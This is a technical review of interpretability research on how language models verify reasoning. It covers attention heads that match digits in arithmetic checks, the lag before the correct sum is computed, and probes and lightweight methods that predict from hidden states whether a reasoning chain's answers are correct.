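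The check can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of its steps right, and its check rejects 10 per cent of the right steps and accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 72 per cent of all steps are right and accepted, and 6 per cent are wrong and accepted, so 92 per cent of the accepted steps are right. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning with unlimited retries, that such a check improves accuracy whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100 per cent.

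After reinforcement learning, the multiplication models were more accurate on the kinds of problem seen in training, but they did not get better overall at checking their steps. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of attempts during training, which makes rejecting a correct step more harmful than accepting a wrong one.

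## Does a model checking arithmetic redo the sum or match the digits?

Many pretrained language models can tell whether a short calculation contains a mistake, although nobody designed a checking procedure for them. Two studies from 2025 traced how the network reaches this verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters as they judged solutions to simple addition problems, and Lee and colleagues examined their 3-billion-parameter CountDown model as it judged its own attempts to reach a target number. In both cases, the verdict depended on attention heads that look back at numbers already in the text. This is a sound test for a CountDown attempt if its arithmetic is right, but in the addition problems it misses most mistakes that the final answer repeats.

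### Tracing a verdict through the network

In the addition study, each prompt contains a word problem, a worked solution and the unfinished sentence "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word is its verdict. A correct solution might read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers put mistakes either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). All sums and final answers, right or wrong, lie between 10 and 19. For each of eight templates and each type of mistake, the researchers generated 6,000 pairs of prompts that are identical except for the mistake.

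Activation patching could show which components matter, but there are too many candidates to patch one by one. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position, where an edge is the route by which one component's output enters a later component. The researchers therefore used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. They ran the model once on each prompt of a pair and then made one backward pass on the corrupted prompt, which here is the one without the mistake. The backward pass gives the rate at which the verdict changes with each activation. If $P$ is the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid", and $z$ is an activation, the estimated effect of patching it is

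$$\Delta P \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\Big|_{z_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

For example, suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The clean output minus the corrupted one is (1, −2), so the patch should raise $P$ by about 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. This estimate assumes that the verdict changes at a constant rate between the two activations, so it can be badly wrong for a component that has an effect only beyond some threshold.

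The researchers ranked the edges by the size of this estimate. They started with the top 100 and added 20 at a time until the selected edges alone reproduced 99 to 101 per cent of the model's logit difference. This took 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, for every model and template.

They then looked for edges that recurred across templates. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 edges appeared in all eight circuits for wrong final answers, and 245 appeared in at least five of the eight circuits for wrong sums. The two sets share 49 edges, which alone recover about 80 per cent of the logit difference for either type of mistake. The overlap is less complete in the mathematics version of the model, where 20 shared edges recover about 47 per cent.

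This overlap suggests that models compare the two written numbers instead of redoing the sum. A model that recalculated 5 + 8 could detect the error in "5 + 8 = 16" as soon as it had read the equation, but it would need a different comparison to detect a final answer that departed from a correct sum. A model that only compared the written numbers would detect both errors in the same way, because 13 and 16 differ whichever comes first. The location of the circuits also fits this second method, since most of their edges lie in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, the first place where both numbers are available.

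However, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model judged both prompts correctly, so the circuits describe successful detection. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show that such a circuit may reveal little about failures. They tested four circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small has to name the recipient of an object. The circuits agreed with the model on 97 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11 to 42 per cent of those it got wrong. One circuit recovered 96 per cent of the average logit difference but reproduced only 15 per cent of the errors. A faithfulness score near 100 per cent therefore can't explain why a model overlooks a mistake, and Bertolazzi and colleagues needed a separate test for that.

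### Consistency heads

Several heads in the circuits attend strongly between matching digits in the sum and the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. An example is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that reads numbers digit by digit. When the sum and the final answer are both 13, this head attends strongly from each digit of the answer to the corresponding digit of the sum. When one is 13 and the other is 16, it still links the two 1s but not the second digits. They also found heads that do the opposite and attend strongly when the numbers differ.

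If the verdict depends on these heads, the model should accept a solution that has the same wrong number in both places. On solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", head 2 showed the same pattern as on an error-free solution. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly, averaged over the eight templates.

| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
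|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

A pair counts only if the model rejects the flawed solution and accepts the correct one. Tossing a coin for each prompt would score 25 per cent, and giving the same verdict every time would score zero. Three of the four models did worse than coin tosses on repeated mistakes because they tended to give both solutions the same verdict. Qwen-2.5-1.5B usually accepted both. The contrast was sharpest in the mathematics model, which was nearly perfect when the numbers disagreed and almost always failed when they agreed. Each model's accuracies for the first two types are almost equal, as expected if the model only compares the numbers.

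To test whether the heads influence the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with a repeated mistake. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from prompts in which only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the mistakes, and the other three models improved after similar patches to between two and six heads. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

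The experiment supports a causal role for the heads, but it exaggerates their normal influence. The researchers multiplied the imported attention patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model, so a head's attention weights, which normally add up to 1, added up to more than 3. The result shows that a strong mismatch signal from these heads can produce the verdict "invalid", but an ordinary signal might not be enough, and other components may also contribute.

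### The correct sum arrives too late

The failure on repeated mistakes is odd because all four models gave the right sum every time when the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =". Using pairs of prompts with different addends, the researchers identified a second set of circuits, which compute the sum, and found most of their edges in the higher layers. They also trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the model's hidden states on prompts with a repeated mistake. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. When the model compares the two written numbers, its hidden states therefore do not yet fully encode the correct sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues call this separation, and the accompanying difference in performance, the validation gap.

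Earlier work on how models do arithmetic suggests why the result appears so late. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B copy the two operands to the position of the equals sign. Individual MLP neurons in the second half of the network then promote candidate answers by simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the logits of numbers between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the operands. No single neuron produces 158, but their small contributions combine to produce it. Probes could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onward. A result built up this way is not available to a head in an early or middle layer.

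A model can also hold information about the correct sum and still write a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and probed its hidden states at the equals sign, just before it answered. They balanced the data so that half the model's answers were wrong. In the last layers, one probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

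The second probe does not seem to have added the operands itself. If it had, it should have succeeded in layer 5, where the researchers could already read the operands' digits accurately, but the correct sum became readable only much deeper in the network. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the correct sum, which the probe refines and the model's output layer may fail to decode.

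The researchers also used their probes to detect errors. When the predicted digit differed from the correct digit, the detector flagged an upcoming mistake. It was over 90 per cent accurate on isolated sums and over 80 per cent accurate on addition steps within short chains of thought. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected up to 11 per cent of the wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong. However, the researchers' software compared the digits, and the experiment provides no evidence that Gemma makes the same comparison itself.

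Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the timing explanation by giving early layers access to the result from a later layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they added the hidden state of layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum to the hidden state of layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated mistakes rose from 12 to roughly 93 per cent, but changed little on pairs in which only the sum was wrong.

This could work because of the positions chosen. After reading "5 + 8 = 1", the model is about to predict the next digit, so its late layers should represent the correct one, 3. The next token in the flawed solution is 6. Adding that late-layer state to the position of the 6 puts the recalculated 3 and the written 6 together before the consistency heads operate.

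This setup also weakens the simpler explanation that an unusual vector in an early layer just pushes the model towards "invalid". The text up to that first digit is the same in both prompts of a pair, and a hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the added vector is the same too. If the researchers treated both prompts alike, a general push would have made the model reject the correct solution as well, and the pair would not have counted. The different verdicts would then have to come from how the vector combines with the written digit.

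The order of the layers does not by itself prevent a proper check, because layers above 22 could attend back to the calculated sum and compare it with the written one. But Qwen-2.5-1.5B has only five layers left at that point, and training does not seem to have produced an effective comparison there. The validation gap is better described as too weak a connection between the part of the network that compares numbers and the part that calculates them.

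Results from the other models only partly fit the timing explanation. Phi-3-Mini fits it, since probes could read the correct sum fairly well in its middle layers and it caught more of the repeated mistakes than any other model. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest. Having the sum early may therefore be necessary for a check but not sufficient. Llama-3.2-3B gained much less from the added state than the other three models, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of their method. Tokenization may also play a part, because Llama-3.2 does not split numbers into digits, so there is no position halfway through the sum from which to take the missing digit.

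### Checking an answer against a given target

In CountDown, the model can compare each attempt with a target that its own mistakes don't change. Lee and colleagues chose the game because this let them predict that attention heads would attend back to the target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct solution and another for the right format. Training made the model's reasoning so uniform that the researchers could automatically find where it judged each attempt.

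They worked backwards from the verdict and forwards from the target. For the backward analysis, they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the verdict from the hidden state just after the model had written a result. The probe's accuracy usually stayed above 90 per cent after the first few layers. They then used its weights to search the MLPs, whose output can be written as a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j(x)\, v_j$$

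Each $v_j$ is a fixed output vector, and $m_j(x)$ is how strongly the current input activates it. In each layer, the researchers selected the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to its "unsolved" direction. When they converted the vectors into tokens, many in the first group promoted words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly". Many in the second group promoted "failed", "not enough" or "impossible", often in Chinese.

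These vectors help express the verdict but do not determine it. Switching off the "success" vectors made the model less certain of a correct solution without reversing its verdict. Switching off the "failed" vectors as well had a stronger effect, even though they should be inactive when a solution is correct. This is because the activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative value instead of zero. A negative value reverses the direction of a "failed" vector, and the reversed vectors often promote words like "successful", so the inactive "failed" vectors were adding some support for success.

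For the forward analysis, the researchers found 33 heads, out of the model's 576, that gave at least 10 per cent of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct, although the number given in an appendix is 25. All but one are in the first 22 layers, mostly before the vectors that represent the verdict. The researchers then estimated from the weights alone how strongly each head's output would activate the "success" vectors. They switched off the highest-scoring heads one after another until the model stopped confirming correct solutions, which took only the three heads described earlier, all in layer 17.

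Without these heads, the "success" vectors' activations fell to around zero and often below it. This suggests that heads in the first half of the network respond to the target and activate "success" vectors in the second half, which then make "this works" more likely.

The test included only correct solutions, so it shows that the model needs the heads to accept an answer, but not whether it also needs them to reject a wrong one. The model may reject by default when it finds no match.

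*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes that removing a head is not "self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role" and recommends controls on new data to separate a real effect from arbitrary disruption. Lee and colleagues compared removing their three heads with removing random sets of three, averaged over five runs, and traced the effect to the "success" vectors, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The choice of these three heads matters less, because other ways of ranking heads led to different sets, some with as many as 17 heads, whose removal also stopped the model from confirming its solutions. One head in layer 17 appears in all of the sets. The researchers therefore describe the three heads as a critical part of a circuit that may be larger.

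The mechanism partly predates reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues gave the base model, Qwen2.5-3B before CountDown training, five worked examples of the game in the same format. Switching off all 33 heads almost always made the model reject a correct solution at first, but switching off only the three had a weaker effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. Ward and colleagues likewise found that a base model already contains a direction that reasoning models use for backtracking.

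The results were weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. The researchers had not trained a probe for this model, so they transferred their existing one, and they lowered the attention threshold to 5 per cent to allow for the longer prompt. This identified 552 of the model's 1,920 heads as target-reading heads, and their scoring method reduced these to 351. Removing the heads usually made the model reject a correct solution, but it often recovered in the next sentence, for example by writing "Wait, 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." With a 10 per cent threshold, which selects fewer heads, only 0.4 per cent of the interventions stopped verification completely, and another 25 per cent delayed it. Even 351 heads are 18 per cent of the model's total, so this experiment doesn't isolate a small circuit like the one in the CountDown model.

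### When is matching enough?

Matching numbers is a good test under two conditions. First, the value being tested must already be in the text, because a head in a middle layer can't use the result of a calculation that finishes later. Second, the number it is compared with must come from somewhere else, so that one mistake can't affect both. CountDown meets both conditions because the model writes out its calculation before judging it, as in "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28", and the prompt supplies the target. In the addition problems, the text doesn't contain a recalculated sum, and the final answer usually repeats the written one. Their agreement shows that the solution copied the number correctly, but not that the number was right.

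Suppose that among 1,000 solutions, 50 contain a wrong sum that the final answer repeats, and another 10 contain a correct sum that the final answer miscopies. A checker that only matches digits, and does so perfectly, would catch the 10 copying mistakes and miss the 50 wrong sums, so it would find a sixth of the flawed solutions. The same checker would score 100 per cent if researchers tested it on planted contradictions.

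Matching can fail in CountDown too. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. Its first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is correct, but it miscalculates 87 − 38 as 116, writes "116 - 3 = 113 (not 46)" and tries something else. The model is right that 113 is not 46, but comparing the result with the target can't show that the mistake is in the first subtraction. A wrong calculation can therefore make the model reject a good solution as well as accept a bad one.

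Unlike context-based verification, prior-based verification requires the model to supply the standard of comparison itself. Lee and colleagues suspect that it uses similar regions of the hidden states, but they say it is less obvious where these would appear. In the layer-22 experiment, Qwen-2.5-1.5B caught most of the repeated mistakes once it had the recalculated digit early enough. This gives their idea some support, since the model may already have much of what it needs for a prior-based check.

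A model can also close the validation gap without changes to its internals by writing the calculation down. If Qwen-2.5-1.5B first wrote its own "5 + 8 = 13" below the flawed solution, the 13 would be in the text, and its early layers could compare it with the 16. The prompts in the addition study require an immediate verdict, so the model can't do this. The study therefore found the gap in judgements made in a single step, and it would be a mistake to apply that finding to a model that works through the problem again before deciding.

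Written checking also has weaknesses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, to write out their reasoning and then judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The checkers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, as expected if they were solving the problems again. Their ability to detect mistakes depended mainly on which model had made them, and stronger models' mistakes were considerably harder to catch. Stronger models may contradict themselves less often, leaving fewer mismatches for a checker to find, but the experiments measured verdicts and did not look inside the models.

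Recalculating also does little to catch an error if it starts from the same false premise. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) studies a method in which a model writes down the governing equations of an applied problem before solving it. In about a quarter of the method's failures, a wrong equation led to a wrong answer, and the model corrected itself in only 1.2 per cent. When the study added an instruction to check the equations and revise any that were wrong, the model never did so. The rest of a solution can follow from a wrong equation without contradiction, just as 16 apples follow from "5 + 8 = 16". The study notes that other instructions or models might produce different results.

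Outside tools avoid shared mistakes for claims they can evaluate. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) points out that many intermediate claims in mathematics, science and code allow direct numerical or symbolic checks. A calculator returns 13 for 5 + 8 whatever the solution contains. But it can't check whether addition was the right operation, and the model still has to repair its reasoning after a failed check.

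*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, so weak checking is not inevitable in small models. The trained models might be recalculating more often or matching digits more thoroughly. Testing them on solutions that repeat a mistake would be a good way to distinguish these explanations.

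None of this shows what the largest current models do. Bertolazzi and colleagues' models have fewer than 4 billion parameters, and their problems require nothing harder than adding two single-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues' evidence for a compact circuit comes from one model trained on one game and is already weaker at 14 billion parameters. Larger models have more layers in which to compare a result after calculating it, and may have learned to do so.

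### Partial checking outside arithmetic

Larger models show a similar weakness in another kind of task. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge scientific claims against clinical trial reports, tables and charts. Existing tests usually make a claim false by changing its most prominent detail, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model can reject it after checking only that detail. The researchers instead wrote false claims whose prominent details were all correct but which misstated a less obvious relationship, so a reader could find the mistake only by combining several pieces of evidence.

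All eight commercial models in the study rejected fewer of these new claims than of the standard false ones, on all three types of evidence. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where accuracy fell from 87 to 61 per cent. Larger size helped but did not eliminate the gap. The largest open model in the study, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, rejected 94 per cent of the standard false claims about clinical trials and 73 per cent of the new ones.

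Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as a shortcut, in which models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest, but a model that tried to check everything and failed at the harder part would show the same drop. Another of their experiments suggests the second explanation. Listing the relevant facts for the models did not consistently help, but explaining how they combine did. Stricter instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones.

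The paper also includes a small test of self-checking, in which GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A rejection counted as valid only if the answer was wrong and the model identified the actual mistake. About a quarter of its rejections were valid, and telling the model to check every condition raised that share by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

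## Can the correctness of a reasoning chain be read from hidden states?

A model's hidden states can differ systematically between right and wrong answers even when the model is bad at judging those answers itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such differences in reasoning models, which often reach an answer, express doubt about it and solve the problem again. On mathematics problems, a simple probe of the hidden states usually predicted correctly whether an intermediate answer was right. Later methods use more of the network's activity or assess single steps, and some perform as well as external checkers hundreds of times their size. Probes have been far less successful at finding the step where a chain fails.

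### Judging the answers inside a long chain

A long chain may contain several answers to the same problem, and each needs its own label. Zhang and colleagues split every chain into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained one of seven expressions, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the true answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the closest chunk that had one. The label describes only the chunk's answer, so a chunk that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still counts as correct.

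The probe's input is $e_i$, the last layer's hidden state at the last token of chunk $i$. Its output is the estimated probability that the answer is right:

$$p_i = \sigma\bigl(\text{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\bigr)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe learn more than a weighted sum. The researchers also tried versions without this middle layer, and each time they kept the smallest of the ten most accurate versions. Of the 24 final probes, 15 were linear.

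Right answers are much more common than wrong ones in the easier datasets, so a probe could do well by calling everything right. To counter this, the researchers weighted the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(w\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $w$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable factor. In one training set, 77% of the answers were right, so $w$ was 0.30. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would have given right and wrong answers equal total weight, but the hyperparameter search resulted in $\alpha = 2$.

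This weighting also shifts the probe's scores, so minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee good calibration. If answers of a certain kind are right 80 per cent of the time, the loss with these settings is lowest when the probe scores them 0.71.

The study covers six models. Five, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, are "distilled", meaning fine-tuned on chains written by the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model on each of four datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder mathematics competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic questions). The table shows each probe's accuracy on new problems from the same dataset, followed by its expected calibration error.

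| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.83 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 / 0.02 | 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.77 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.62 / 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.89 / 0.06 | 0.91 / 0.13 | 0.70 / 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.83 / 0.03 | 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.03 |
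| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.03 |

These results are slightly weaker than Zhang and colleagues' summary of them, which reports calibration errors below 0.1 and AUROCs above 0.7. Two calibration errors on AIME are 0.13 and 0.14, QwQ-32B has an error of 0.13 on MATH, and three more round to 0.10. The AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic is 0.67. The AIME figures are also imprecise, because the test set has only 30 problems and the researchers dropped chains that ran past 30,000 tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this left 104 chunks from 25 problems.

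A weak probe can also have high accuracy. On AIME, the precision and recall reported for R1-Distill-Llama-8B imply that only about 12 per cent of the test answers were right, so labelling every answer wrong would have been about 88 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for the probe. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe accepted nearly all the answers and caught very few of the wrong ones, yet its calibration error was only 0.03. The evidence is stronger on MATH, where the probes for the larger models recognised both right and wrong answers well.

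### Does the probe work on other datasets?

If the probe learned a general sign of correctness, it should also work on problems unlike those in its training data. The next table shows its results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with AUROC first and calibration error second.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
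| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes are nearly interchangeable on those two datasets. On AIME, probes trained on other datasets often still rank answers well but are poorly calibrated. The KnowLogic probe ranks AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME itself, which has an AUROC of 0.80, but its calibration error is 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. The MATH probe is probably miscalibrated because most answers in its training data were right, while most AIME answers were wrong. This would make its scores too high even if it ranked the answers well.

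Transfer from mathematics to logic was poor, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63, although even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67. The study's appendix has similar tables for the other five models, but they are hard to rely on because they give nearly the same within-dataset values for every model, and several of these values contradict the main results.

### Is the signal there before the answer?

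Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on hidden states at the end of every paragraph within a chunk to predict whether the chunk's coming answer would be right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79 per cent at the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower 95 per cent of the way through. Most of the improvement came in the first tenth and the last tenth.

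About 70 per cent of the test answers were right, so a probe with 65 per cent accuracy early on does no better than one that calls every answer right. The early predictions may also depend on previous answers, because by the second or third chunk the model has usually already answered the same problem, and it often reaches the same answer again. A probe applied before the next answer could therefore predict its correctness from traces of the previous one in the hidden states. Testing only the first chunk of each chain would remove this possibility.

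The rise in the last tenth is more informative because something becomes readable there that was not readable before. It could be the answer the model is about to write, or a judgement about that answer.

### Do reasoning models carry a stronger signal?

The researchers suggest that models acquire this information when they learn to write long chains. They base this on a comparison between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model that writes short chains. On MATH, the probe for the ordinary model had a lower AUROC and worse calibration.

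However, the two probes were trained on different kinds of data. The reasoning model's 1,000 training problems produced 6,259 chunks, whereas the ordinary model's whole output for each problem was a single example. The researchers partly allowed for this by also testing the reasoning model's probe on final answers only, but its training data stayed the same. The two models also fail on different problems, and one model's failures may be easier to recognise than the other's. A fairer comparison would train both probes on the same number of final answers. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also found decodable error signals in instruction-tuned models, which counts against a sharp divide between reasoning and ordinary models.

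### Stopping when the probe is confident

A probe that detects correct answers can save computation by ending a reasoning chain early. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers in each chain in order and stopped the chain at the first score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, a chain whose first three answers scored 0.62, 0.88 and 0.93 would stop at the second answer.

On MATH with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, full chains gave 88.6 per cent accuracy. Stopping once the probe's score reached 0.9 kept that accuracy and saved 19 per cent of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract, and accuracy fell to 88.2 per cent, a difference of about two problems in 500. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4 per cent, compared with about 82.5 per cent when stopping after a fixed number of answers and using a similar number of tokens.

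The researchers applied the rule to finished chains, so a live system might save less. Their method identifies the end of a chunk by the "wait" or "alternatively" that opens the next one, and by then the model has already begun to continue. The experiment shows that many chains continue after reaching a correct answer and that an outside program can often detect when they have reached it. It does not show whether the model itself can use the signal.

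### Reading more than one hidden state

Four later methods use more of the network's activity than a single hidden state. The methods in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) and *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluate whole outputs. Those in *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) evaluate single steps. All four leave the language model's own weights unchanged, although the last method replaces some of the model's components.

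| Method | Judges | Reads | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu | A whole output, finished or not | Last-layer hidden states and every attention pattern | Final answers, right or wrong |
| Clue, Liang and colleagues | A whole chain | The change in hidden states from start to end, in all layers | Final answers, right or wrong |
| ReProbe, Ni and colleagues | One step | Hidden states in all layers, or attention weights and logits | Step labels from a language model |
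| Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, Zhao and colleagues | One step | Features of a graph of the computation | Step labels from a program or a language model |

Gnosis keeps information from the whole text. It compresses the last layer's hidden states into a fixed number of positions, for example 192, and shrinks each head's attention pattern to a small grid. Two encoders summarise the hidden states and the attention patterns, and a final network combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters in total. For training, Ghasemabadi and Niu generated answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions and compared them with the known answers.

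On competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95. A probe like that of Zhang and colleagues, which reads only the final answer token, reached 0.86, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to score answers reached 0.90. The gap between Gnosis and the single-token probe was larger on trivia, where Gnosis reached 0.87 and the probe 0.71. The mathematics problems came from competitions of different difficulty, so some of the 0.95 may come from detecting which competition a problem belongs to. On mathematics answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, Gnosis scored 0.85, below the 0.92 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored by judging the text.

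Gnosis came close to its best accuracy after 40 per cent of an output, although it was trained only on complete outputs. This could help a system abandon a failing chain early. A version trained on Qwen3-1.7B also judged mathematics answers from a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family. Its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. Ghasemabadi and Niu say such transfer works best between models with similar writing styles, and they do not expect Gnosis to judge unrelated models.

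### Comparing a chain with two averages

Clue is much simpler. It subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, which should remove some of what the prompt contributes:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

Liang and colleagues computed this change for 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong chains from each model and averaged it within each group. To judge a new chain, Clue measures the distance from its change to each average at every layer, then takes the mean across layers. It classifies the chain as right or wrong according to which average is closer. Suppose that, at a single layer, the average change is (2, 0) for right chains and (0, 2) for wrong ones. A new chain with a change of (1.5, 1) is 1.12 from the first and 1.80 from the second, so Clue classifies it as right. The method needs labelled chains but doesn't adjust any weights.

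Clue was 80.9 per cent accurate at judging whether a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model's AIME 2024 answers were correct. GPT-4o was 58.6 per cent accurate when it saw only the text after the reasoning, and 47.5 per cent when it also saw the reasoning. Clue was 81.1 per cent accurate on answers from the stronger Polaris-4B model, but this is much weaker evidence because Polaris gets 79.2 per cent of the answers right, so accepting every answer would be nearly as accurate.

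Clue can also choose among many attempts at a problem. The researchers sampled 64 answers per problem, kept the 16 closest to the "right" average and took the most common answer among them. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, this raised accuracy from 56.7 per cent, with a vote among all 64, to 70.0 per cent, a gain of four problems out of 30. DeepConf, which filters answers by the model's token probabilities, did not improve on the plain vote in this test, but it equalled Clue's best AIME 2024 result on a stronger 8-billion-parameter model.

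The method is less reliable when it picks a single answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Clue's top choice for Polaris was right 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for a randomly chosen answer. A vote among its top 16 did better, at 59.6 per cent. The ranking evidently contains some information about correctness, but the top-ranked chain is not always a good choice.

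Liang and colleagues also found a clearer separation in two models trained by reinforcement learning than in two trained to imitate existing chains. They suggest this is because imitation gives a model no examples of failure. Yet five of the six models studied by Zhang and colleagues learned by imitation, and trained probes worked well on them. The information may be present in both kinds of model, but Liang and colleagues' method, which relies on two averages, may be too crude to find it in models trained by imitation. Their four models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

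The first version of *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* describes correctness as "geometrically separable" in hidden states. The published version (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the milder phrase "measurable geometric differences", which fits the overlapping results better.

### Judging one step at a time

A system that judges individual steps can assess a reasoning chain before it reaches an answer. The usual tool is a process reward model, a separate language model that scores each step from the text of the chain. ReProbe instead uses a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters that takes as input the activations of the model that wrote the chain. It processes the activations at each token, averages the results over the step, and outputs a probability that the step is correct.

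Ni and colleagues trained their probe on about 32,000 reasoning chains for mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the original model labelled the steps, given the correct final answer. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels, which agreed with human labels about 90 to 95 per cent of the time.

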